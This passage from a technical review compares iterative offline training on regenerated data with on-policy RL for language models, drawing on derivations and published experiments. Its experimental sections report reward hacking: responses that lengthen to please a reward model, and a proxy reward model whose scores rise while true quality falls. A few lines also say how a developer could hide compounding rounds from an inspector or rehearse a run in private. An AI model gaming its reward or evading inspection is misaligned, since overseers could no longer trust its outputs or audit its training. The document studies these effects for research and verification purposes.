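Training then maximises the average of $\log p$, which weights each prompt by $1/p$ and so puts much more weight on hard prompts. This holds exactly if the developer samples responses to each prompt until one is correct. If the developer instead draws a fixed number of samples $M$ and skips prompts for which none is correct, the weight becomes $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$.

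They apply the same analysis to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular on-policy algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With large groups, it maximises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, up to scale. Subtracting the average makes wrong responses less likely as well as right ones more likely. This reduces noise without changing the average update direction, so discarding wrong answers does less harm than one might expect.

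The table gives the weight that each method puts on a small improvement in $p$.

| Success rate on the prompt | REINFORCE | Equal weight per prompt, sampling until correct | Equal weight per prompt, 32 samples | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

ReST-EM's limit of ten correct solutions per problem falls between REINFORCE and equal weighting. A developer can therefore change which RL objective a round approximates by changing how many training examples each prompt gets. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain average. Under all of them, the optimum for a flexible enough model is to answer every prompt correctly. Their analysis assumes fresh samples at each update, so within a round it is exact only at the start.

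### Many rounds with a soft filter

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered outputs. In their example, an image generator offers a user four pictures, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data.

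In their model, each round draws $K$ candidates from the current policy and picks candidate $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+\dots+e^{r(y_K)}} .$$

This filter is soft, because a better candidate is more likely to win but not certain to. With many candidates, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, so the chance that a response enters the dataset depends only on its own reward. If the next model reproduces the filtered data perfectly, then

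$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,t\,r(y)} .$$

Each round multiplies the probability of a response $y$ by $e^{r(y)}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. After $t$ rounds, the policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whose solution is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Under these conditions, $t$ rounds of ordinary supervised training give exactly the same policy as KL-regularised RL with $\beta = 1/t$.

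Suppose that a model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After $t$ rounds the success rate is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{t}}{0.1\,e^{t}+0.9},$$

which is about 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five.

These figures depend on how strongly the filter favors correct answers. Here a correct answer is $e\approx 2.7$ times as likely to enter the dataset as a wrong one. If the reward for a correct answer were 5 instead of 1, one round would have the same effect as five rounds do here. A filter that never accepted a wrong answer would take the ideal model to 100% in a single round, from any starting rate above zero. The formula therefore does not give a minimum number of rounds. When a developer with a reliable answer checker needs several rounds, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as limited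 samples or imperfect training.

The number of candidates, $K$, also limits how far each round can move the model. Ferbach and colleagues show that one round can multiply a response's probability by at most $K$. In the example, the first round raises the success rate from 10% to about 18% with four candidates, compared with 23% with many.

*Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO* (Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2025) links rejection-sampling fine-tuning of diffusion models to PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise.

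### Lost variety and amplified errors

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop continues indefinitely, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward responses that the starting model could produce. Those responses keep their original relative probabilities. In one experiment, they used a classifier's probability of "airplane" as the reward for an image generator trained on ten classes of picture. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. Over ten rounds, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, the shares of the ten classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not tied to a particular class.

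Mixing in data from the starting model prevents this. Suppose one third of each new dataset is filtered responses, each chosen from two candidates, and the other two thirds are responses from the starting model. By their theorem, the model's reward still rises, but the model stays within about 0.69 nats of the starting model however many rounds the developer runs.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to curators who have different tastes and sometimes choose inconsistently. Without outside data, the loop still converges, but a small change in the reward can change where it ends. The exponential formula suggests why. If a scorer overrates one response by 0.1, the error multiplies that response's relative probability by $e^{0.1t}$ after $t$ rounds, which is 1.6 after five rounds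 and 148 after fifty. Adding enough reference data makes the loop stable, and with $K$ candidates any share above $(K-1)/K$ is enough.

### DPO with a fixed or a reset reference

DPO rounds compound in the same way only if the reference model changes. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) restate in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO's target policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward behind the preferences. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$.

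If the developer resets the reference to the latest checkpoint each round, and each round reaches its target, then

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{\,t\,r/\beta},$$

so $t$ rounds act like one round with a penalty of $\beta/t$. If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, every round has the same target, $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. Later rounds can bring an imperfectly trained model closer to that target but can't take it further. With $\beta = 1$ and the 10% example, the reset version goes through 23%, 69% and 94%, while the fixed version stays at 23%.

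A developer can get the same compounding while keeping the original reference by dividing $\beta$ by the round number. An inspector who checked only the reference model's weights would miss this.

### Best-of-n rounds

Filters that rank responses compound much faster. RAFT's filter uses best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. The Google DeepMind paper *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states that applying best-of-$n$ to its own output $M$ times is equivalent to a single best-of-$n^M$ from the original model.

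Each response has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. The best of $n$ responses falls below rank $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. If the next checkpoint reproduces this distribution exactly, each of its responses falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, and the best of $n$ of them does so with probability $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After $t$ rounds the exponent is $n^t$.

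Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore match one round of best-of-1,024, but use 20 samples per prompt in total instead of 1,024. The average response from the final model outranks 99.9% of the original model's responses.

The distance from the starting model follows from the same formula. The best of $N$ responses has density $N u^{N-1}$ relative to the starting model, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

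$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 5.9 nats for $N = 1{,}024$. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous checkpoint. Five such steps add up to 3.2 nats, well below the true total, because KL divergences do not simply add.

Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-$N$ is the exact solution of a KL-regularised RL problem. When no two responses have the same score, the reward is $\log u$ and the KL penalty has weight $1/(N-1)$. With best-of-4, that weight falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/1,023 after five, whereas the soft filter's falls only to 1/5. The soft filter applies the same standard every round, but best-of-$N$ ranks each response against others from the current model, so its standard rises as the model improves.

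The table compares the ideal success rates for a prompt that the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time.

| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter with many candidates, or DPO with $\beta=1$ and a reset reference | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| DPO with $\beta=1$ and a fixed reference | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
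| Only correct answers kept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best-of-$n$ result depends on a scorer that never changes and on a model that learns the selected distribution exactly. Sessa and colleagues tested a version of it on text summarisation, using an $n$ of 2 or 4 and sampling from an "anchor" checkpoint that they replaced every 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising, while runs that only imitated the best of 4, 8 or 16 responses from the original model levelled off. This supports the compounding argument, but half of their loss was a policy-gradient term computed on fresh samples, so the experiment doesn't show that fixed datasets alone would have done as well.

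### Prompts that no sample solves

Even if one round is enough with a perfect filter, real runs need more, partly because many prompts yield no correct answers to train on. A model that succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$ gets at least one correct answer in $M$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^M$. With 32 samples, this is about 3% when $p$ is 0.1%, 27.5% when $p$ is 1%, and about 81% when $p$ is 5%.

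Ferbach and colleagues' formula treats the responses to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to solve some can help with others. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with a 1% success rate each, and about 275 yield a correct answer in the first round. If training on those answers raises the success rate on the other 725 to 5%, the second round yields correct answers for about 584 of them, compared with about 199 without the improvement. Corrêa and colleagues describe a similar process in their planning experiment, where solutions to easy tasks helped later checkpoints solve harder ones.

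A developer can replace some rounds by drawing more samples per prompt. At a 1% success rate, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, but at 0.1% this takes about 3,000. More samples do not help if the model never solves the prompt, and on-policy RL has the same problem. Davis and Recht emphasise that no policy-gradient method can make progress when neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer. However, on-policy RL can return to an unsolved prompt after a few updates, while a fixed dataset leaves it out until the next round.

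A round also changes the model less than the formulas allow, because developers usually stop training well before the model fits the correct answers exactly. At a 10% success rate, 32 samples contain about three correct answers, and a model that fitted those three exactly would mostly have memorised them.

### How few batches a learner needs

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the question for clinical trials, in which doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next group's treatment. They model it as a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. In the batched version, it must choose each batch of pulls using only the results of earlier batches.

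*Batched bandit problems* (2015) analysed the case of two arms, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the results to any number. Their learner pulls every remaining arm equally often during a batch, then drops the arms that look clearly worse. With $M$ batches and $T$ pulls, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})},$$

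apart from logarithmic factors. A learner that can adjust after every pull achieves $\sqrt{KT}$. For a million pulls, the formula gives 1,000 times that regret with one batch, 10 times with two, 2.7 times with three and 1.25 times with five. In general, about $\log\log T$ batches are both necessary and sufficient, and this number grows extremely slowly.

A stricter standard requires regret to be nearly as low as possible when the gaps between the arms are large, not only in the worst case. This takes more batches, roughly $\log T$. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that once there are a constant times $\log T$ batches, adjusting after every pull would reduce regret by at most a constant factor. Gao and colleagues prove that choosing the batch sizes as results arrive, instead of fixing them in advance, hardly helps either.

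These theorems apply to a known set of arms that the learner can pull at will, with independent, normally distributed noise in the payouts. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses and can't try one that it almost never samples. The results make it plausible that a few large rounds could replace thousands of small updates, but they don't establish how many rounds a language model would need.

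*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies iterative DPO in a setting closer to language models. The reference model stays fixed, so the rounds approach one target instead of compounding. Progress depends on coverage, which measures how well the model's samples represent the differences that matter under the target policy. A large enough batch brings the model closer to the target, which improves its coverage and makes the next batch more informative.

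The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples in total, where $C$ reflects how poor the starting model's coverage may be. In the worst case, a learner with samples only from the starting model needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these totals are $4.6\,C$ and $10{,}000\,C$ samples. Kim and colleagues also design a sampling scheme that needs only two rounds, by choosing the most informative pairs instead of sampling them from the model alone.

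Their proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with no additional labelling error, that the trained model can represent the target policy exactly, and that its log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the response. A neural network's features change as it trains, so the logarithmic rate indicates what is possible but does not predict what a network will achieve.

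Tasks with many steps may need more rounds. Researchers in "deployment-efficient" RL study how few times a learner must collect new data in such tasks. For example, an agent might face ten locked doors in a row, each with 100 possible codes, and get credit for every door it opens. In 1,000 attempts, about ten get through the first door and probably none get through the second. After training on those ten, the next checkpoint can open the first door reliably and start on the second. At this rate the agent needs about ten rounds, one per door. With ten times as many attempts per round, about one would get through two doors, so the developer could roughly halve the number of rounds. For long agentic tasks, the number of rounds may therefore depend on how many things the model has to discover in sequence.

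### When the model cannot represent the target

Most of these results assume that the model can fit its target exactly. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF reaches the same ideal policy as offline DPO if both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough. In that case, with unlimited data, fresh samples affect only the speed of training.

Shi and colleagues consider the case where neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the truth and the two have equivalent limitations. RLHF and offline DPO again reach equally good policies, but on some problems online DPO, which regenerates its pairs as the model changes, does strictly better. A limited model has to make errors somewhere. Offline training reduces them on the responses in the original dataset, while training on fresh data reduces them on the responses the current model writes. On the problems where online DPO does better,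 no amount of extra data from the starting model would make up for the missing rounds.

Fresh samples do not always improve DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a problem where the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy. In this problem, RLHF finds the best policy available, while online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make it behave more like RL. They also tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), freezing the first half of its layers to limit what it could learn. With an accurate reward model, RLHF did better than online DPO. Rounds of DPO may therefore be a weaker substitute for RL when the model is small relative to the task.

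Sampling from a model creates no new information about what people want, so Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why RL should have any advantage. They find most support for the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one. When it is, a simple reward model can be learned from relatively little data, and RL only needs to search among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. Repeated rounds that use a reward model as the filter should share much of this advantage, because they also rely on the easier task of judging. Offline DPO on a single set of human preferences has no separate reward model, so it has to learn the harder task directly.

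## Experiments that vary how often the data is regenerated

The most direct way to measure the value of fresh data is to change only the refresh interval $s$, the number of updates between regenerations, and keep the model, prompts, loss and total number of updates the same. This shows how performance varies with the number of times the developer regenerates the data. A run of $T$ updates uses about $T/s$ datasets, so even an interval that sounds long can mean hundreds of rounds.

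Researchers have mostly run these experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and chat prompts that the model answers in a single response. The curves are therefore weak evidence about much larger models, and even weaker evidence about tasks like the row of locked doors in the previous section, where an agent has to discover one thing before it can attempt the next.

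### DPO on mathematics problems

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the data was regenerated, from using a single dataset for the whole run to generating new data at every update. It also trained the model with fully on-policy GRPO for comparison.

In the mathematics runs, a program checked each final answer, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows percent accuracy on three tests.

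| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Datasets per 4,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | – |
| DPO, never regenerated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 1 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 40 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 400 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 4,000 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 4,000 |

On Math500, training on a single dataset raised accuracy by 6.3 points. The gain was 11.5 points when the data was regenerated every 100 updates and 11.3 when it was regenerated at every update. The differences among the runs with fresh data are too small to rank them, given standard errors of about 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23. These errors reflect only the randomness in sampling answers from a trained model, and repeating the training could add further variation.

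The last column is an estimate because the paper's appendix gives a batch size of 64 for these runs but not the number of updates. The training set had about 257,000 problems, so one pass would take about 4,000 updates. If Lanchantin and colleagues stopped after a quarter of a pass, the run with $s = 100$ used ten datasets. If they trained for 15,000 updates, their maximum for runs on combined mathematics and chat data, it used 150 datasets. The result shows that on-policy training is unnecessary here, but not that three or four rounds are enough.

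The offline run also kept its original reference model throughout, while the other DPO runs replaced theirs whenever they regenerated the data. As explained in the previous section, replacing the reference lets DPO move further from its starting point. Some of the five-point gap between offline training and $s = 100$ may therefore be due to the updated reference rather than the fresh data.

### DPO on chat prompts

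The chat experiment avoids this problem because all the DPO runs kept the original reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, scored the responses with a reward model, and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst. They trained for 1,500 updates with 32 prompts per batch. They tested the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both use a GPT-4 model to judge responses. The AlpacaEval score corrects for response length.

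| Training | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o | Datasets in 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | – |
| DPO, never regenerated | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 1 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 150 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 300 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 1,500 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 1,500 |

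Training on a single dataset gave less than half the improvement of fully online DPO on AlpacaEval. With $s = 10$, the model came close to the online result on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard when the older GPT-4 model was the judge, but fell about seven points short on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was. The dataset counts are upper limits, though 150 is still far more than "a few rounds". Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on held-out prompts, which may have come before the end of the run.

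Lanchantin and colleagues also tried $s = 100$, which would have meant 15 datasets, but found it too unstable to report. The instability may have come from the small number of prompts or the optimiser settings rather than from using only 15 datasets. With 1,000 prompts, a run goes through the dataset in about 31 updates, so at $s = 100$ it trains on each pair about three times before replacing it. The chat runs also used a much smaller value than the mathematics runs for epsilon, a setting of the Adam optimiser, and they report that raising epsilon makes DPO more stable. A developer with more prompts and different settings might be able to regenerate the data less often.

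*Humanline* (2025) used a slightly longer interval for online DPO on a similar task. Regenerating the data every 32 updates (1,024 prompts) gave the best performance. At that interval, 1,500 updates would take about 47 datasets.

### Less varied and longer responses

On-policy RL often makes a model's responses less varied. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply at every regeneration interval, including $s = 100$, so infrequent regeneration reproduced this side effect of RL along with its benefits.

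Lanchantin and colleagues measured no fall in entropy in the offline run. However, they computed entropy on the rollouts used for training, which in this run all came from the starting model, so the measurement could not have detected a fall. They also added a reward for high entropy to the DPO loss, at several strengths, but this did not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less on chat prompts, possibly because the reward model gives graded scores instead of marking each response right or wrong.

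Responses to chat prompts also grew longer in both the online and the semi-online runs, because the reward model gave long ones higher scores. This is a mild form of reward hacking, and regenerating the data only every five or ten updates did not prevent it. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by adjusting the reward for length when they chose a checkpoint.

On mathematics problems, the opposite happened in some runs. The starting model's shorter responses were more often correct, and models trained with online DPO and a fixed reference sometimes learned to write extremely short ones, which lowered their accuracy. Updating the reference along with the data prevented this, which is surprising if one thinks of a fixed reference as the more cautious choice.

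### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether fresh data prevents this. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks plus a mathematics test and two safety tests.

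They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on filtered responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the other on filtered responses from the starting model itself. All runs lasted two epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the performance loss in percentage points for the two smallest models, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT on the larger model's data | SFT on the starting model's data | GRPO |
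|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

One round of training on the model's own correct responses caused nearly as much forgetting as training on another model's, except on IFEval. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after ten epochs.

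Chen and colleagues then tried "Iterative-SFT", in which the latest checkpoint writes a new dataset at the start of each epoch. They tested it on IFEval and MMLU with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training until it matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's data. It caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. They plot these results but don't give exact figures or the total number of rounds in the text. If they sampled five responses per prompt, as they did for one-round SFT, an epoch lasted at most about 500 updates. RL usually regenerates its data more often than that, but this interval was short enough to remove most of the forgetting.

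They also checked whether other features of GRPO could explain the result. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses within a group as GRPO does, also forgot far less than those trained with SFT in most cases. On-policy data is the most likely remaining explanation.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why on-policy data might reduce forgetting. They represented a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old skills and one for the new task, and moved the new-task hump to a new target. Training on samples from the target, as SFT does, also drew probability away from the old-skills hump. Training on the model's own samples moved the new-task hump and left the other largely intact. With only one hump, however, training on the model's own samples caused slightly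 more forgetting than training on target samples, and it also caused forgetting when the target was far away.

Fresh data does not always preserve skills the model already had, at least when the reward comes from a model biased toward long responses. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran fully online DPO on chat prompts, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. In a model they had first trained on mathematics, the same chat training cut accuracy from 58.7% to 33.3%.

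In another experiment, Chen and colleagues saved the rollouts from a GRPO run and used them as a fixed dataset for SFT. The resulting model improved slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. This suggests that a developer who rehearsed the loop in private, as described in the first section, could keep most of the effects of RL in the public run, even under a whole-run dataset commitment.

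### Three rounds with a perfect scorer

Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger model, Llama 3 70B. They ran their three-round offline method, with one dataset per round, alongside an online version that generated new responses for every update and reset the reference model just as often.

After one round, the online model's responses beat the starting model's on 85.7% of test prompts, compared with 75.9% for the offline model. After three rounds, the figures were 90.1% for the online model and 90.3% for the offline model. The online model still had a slightly higher average reward, but that lead had shrunk by about half. Offline training on three datasets had therefore come close to matching online training on as many as 750 small batches.

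However, each offline round went through at least 100,000 prompts, while the online version used at most 16,000 per round because generating responses during training was slow. With only one run of each version, the comparison shows that training on three large datasets can compete with online training that uses far fewer prompts per round, but not that it would match online training on the same number of prompts.

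The same reward model scored the responses during training and the final results, so this experiment could not reveal reward hacking. To study reward hacking, Sun and colleagues trained a second reward model on preference data labelled by the first, and ran online training against it. The second reward model's scores kept rising while the first's fell. At 70 billion parameters, the best checkpoint from the main online method beat the starting model only 52.9% of the time. Offline training with the first reward model's scores gave a win rate of 77.1%.

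Sun and colleagues argue that iterative training is much less likely to cause reward hacking because it usually has fewer than ten rounds. This is plausible but untested, because they did not run the iterative version against the second reward model.

### Three rounds with a poor scorer

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, provide some evidence against relying on a small number of rounds for safety. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by a "golden" reward model that stood in for human judgement. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate preference model on those labels, then used it to label new responses in each of three rounds. They repeated the experiment with some of the original labels flipped at random.

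The table shows how often each model's responses beat the starting model's, according to the golden reward model.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO overtook offline DPO by the third round. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO made the model much worse than it was before training, and most of the decline happened in the first round. Offline DPO on the same flipped labels did almost no harm.

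This situation differs somewhat from the one Sun and colleagues had in mind. A preference model trained on nearly random labels is poor from the start, whereas reward hacking usually involves a fairly good scorer that fails once the model learns to exploit it. Still, capping the number of rounds would not have prevented the collapse, because even a single round can be harmful when the filter is bad enough.

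### Gaining the benefit without regenerating the data

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to get the advantages of iterative DPO from one fixed dataset. They suspected that part of the advantage comes from the separate preference model rather than the fresh responses. In their tests, the preference model picked the best and worst of several responses more accurately than a DPO-trained model did when its probabilities were used to measure preference. This fits Swamy and colleagues' argument, described in the previous section, that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one.

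DP3O trains a preference model on the fixed dataset and uses its estimates to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO treats every preferred response as certainly better. If the preference model gives a preferred response only a 70% chance of being better, DP3O trains toward a probability between 70% and 100%. The policy then learns less from doubtful comparisons, and the developer doesn't have to generate new responses.

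Zhang and colleagues measured each method's average win rate against the starting model's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset. With clean labels, this was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO after three rounds. On these figures, DP3O closed only about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. Training took 1.55 hours for DP3O and 2.67 hours for iterative DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O had the higher win rate, at 59.6% compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO.

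A rule allowing only one dataset would therefore remove some of the benefit of iterative training, but less than a comparison with ordinary DPO suggests.

### Stale rollouts in asynchronous RL

Engineers may lengthen the refresh interval to reduce the time that training machines sit idle. In ordinary on-policy RL, these machines wait while the model writes its responses, and a few very long responses can hold up a whole batch. Asynchronous RL runs generation and training at the same time, but the rollouts are then stale, meaning that they were generated with weights several updates old.

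A training method that tolerates stale rollouts may still need many rounds of data generation. If a generator receives new weights after every update but its responses arrive 16 updates late, the run has a lag of 16 but uses thousands of small datasets. Lag can be converted into a number of datasets only if the generator keeps the same weights throughout each interval.

Without corrections, stale rollouts usually slow learning and eventually destabilise it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different caps on the lag and found that higher caps slowed improvement over the first 400 updates. In *GAC* (2026), standard GRPO lost accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed at 32. A correction that controls how closely successive updates align kept training stable at both levels. With this correction and a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning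 tests, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training.

The staleness a run can tolerate also depends on how far each update moves the model. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the interval $s$, the number of updates for which the generator kept the same weights. Runs stayed stable when the product $s\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore required halving the learning rate. In further runs on the larger model, a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$ was also stable.

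Rewards could rise at first even in a run that later collapsed. With $s = 32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, training collapsed after 320 updates, or ten datasets. Reducing the learning rate to $8\times10^{-8}$ kept the 3-billion-parameter model stable for about 1,400 updates, or 44 datasets.

This pattern implies a minimum number of rounds for standard GRPO. A run with $N$ datasets has a total learning rate of $Ns\eta$. If $s\eta$ can't exceed roughly $3\times10^{-6}$, a run needs about 40 datasets to match the stable run's total. Longer rounds would not reduce this number, because each update would have to be smaller.

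Song and colleagues' limit on the product of the interval and the learning rate does not carry over to other losses. Lanchantin and colleagues trained with DPO on mathematics, using an interval of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product was more than 30 times the limit, but the run did as well as online training.

### Four datasets instead of 1,024

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, show most clearly how results change with the number of rounds when there are only a few. They trained for 4,096 updates of 32 prompts each. Their standard GRPO runs generated new rollouts every four updates, or 1,024 times. Their modified version, μ-GRPO, used four rounds, each of which froze the model, generated a large dataset, and trained on it for 1,024 updates.

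They first worked out why standard GRPO does badly with such old data. GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and limits how far training can push that ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. As the model changes, more tokens leave this range and stop contributing, so learning levels off. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast learning, but the model later collapsed.

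The collapse came from low-scoring responses. Training repeatedly made them less likely, until some contained a token that the current model would almost never write. Training kept adjusting the tokens after it, even though the model would no longer reach that context. μ-GRPO therefore drops a low-scoring response once the probability of any of its tokens falls below a small fraction of its original value. This fraction was about one ten-thousandth in the paper's analysis.

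The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Refresh interval | Datasets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 4 | 1,024 | 47.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 1,024 | 4 | 41.8% |
| μ-GRPO | 512 | 8 | 47.3% |
| μ-GRPO | 1,024 | 4 | 48.0% |
| μ-GRPO | 2,048 | 2 | 46.1% |
| μ-GRPO | 4,096 | 1 | 45.7% |

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, four datasets were enough to match 1,024, and one came within two points. The number of datasets mattered much less than Lanchantin and colleagues' results with DPO would suggest. Tian and colleagues pick the best checkpoint using the same tests they use to compare methods, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Standard GRPO lost 5.5 points with four datasets, which is less likely to be noise.

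Results on the other models were mostly similar. With four datasets, μ-GRPO scored slightly higher than standard GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, 2.5 points higher on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 2.1 points lower on Qwen3-8B. In a programming experiment, μ-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 8.2% to 38.6% in 45.7 hours of training, while standard GRPO raised it to 39.3% in 98.9 hours.

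Some of these results conflict with the other work on staleness. Standard GRPO at an interval of 1,024 levelled off in Tian and colleagues' experiments, but by Song and colleagues' rule it should have collapsed at any ordinary learning rate. M2PO, another correction method, fell four to five points short of on-policy training at a staleness of 16 in *GAC*, but in Tian and colleagues' tests on the same model family it nearly matched standard GRPO at 1,024. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal, and each team found that its own method worked best.

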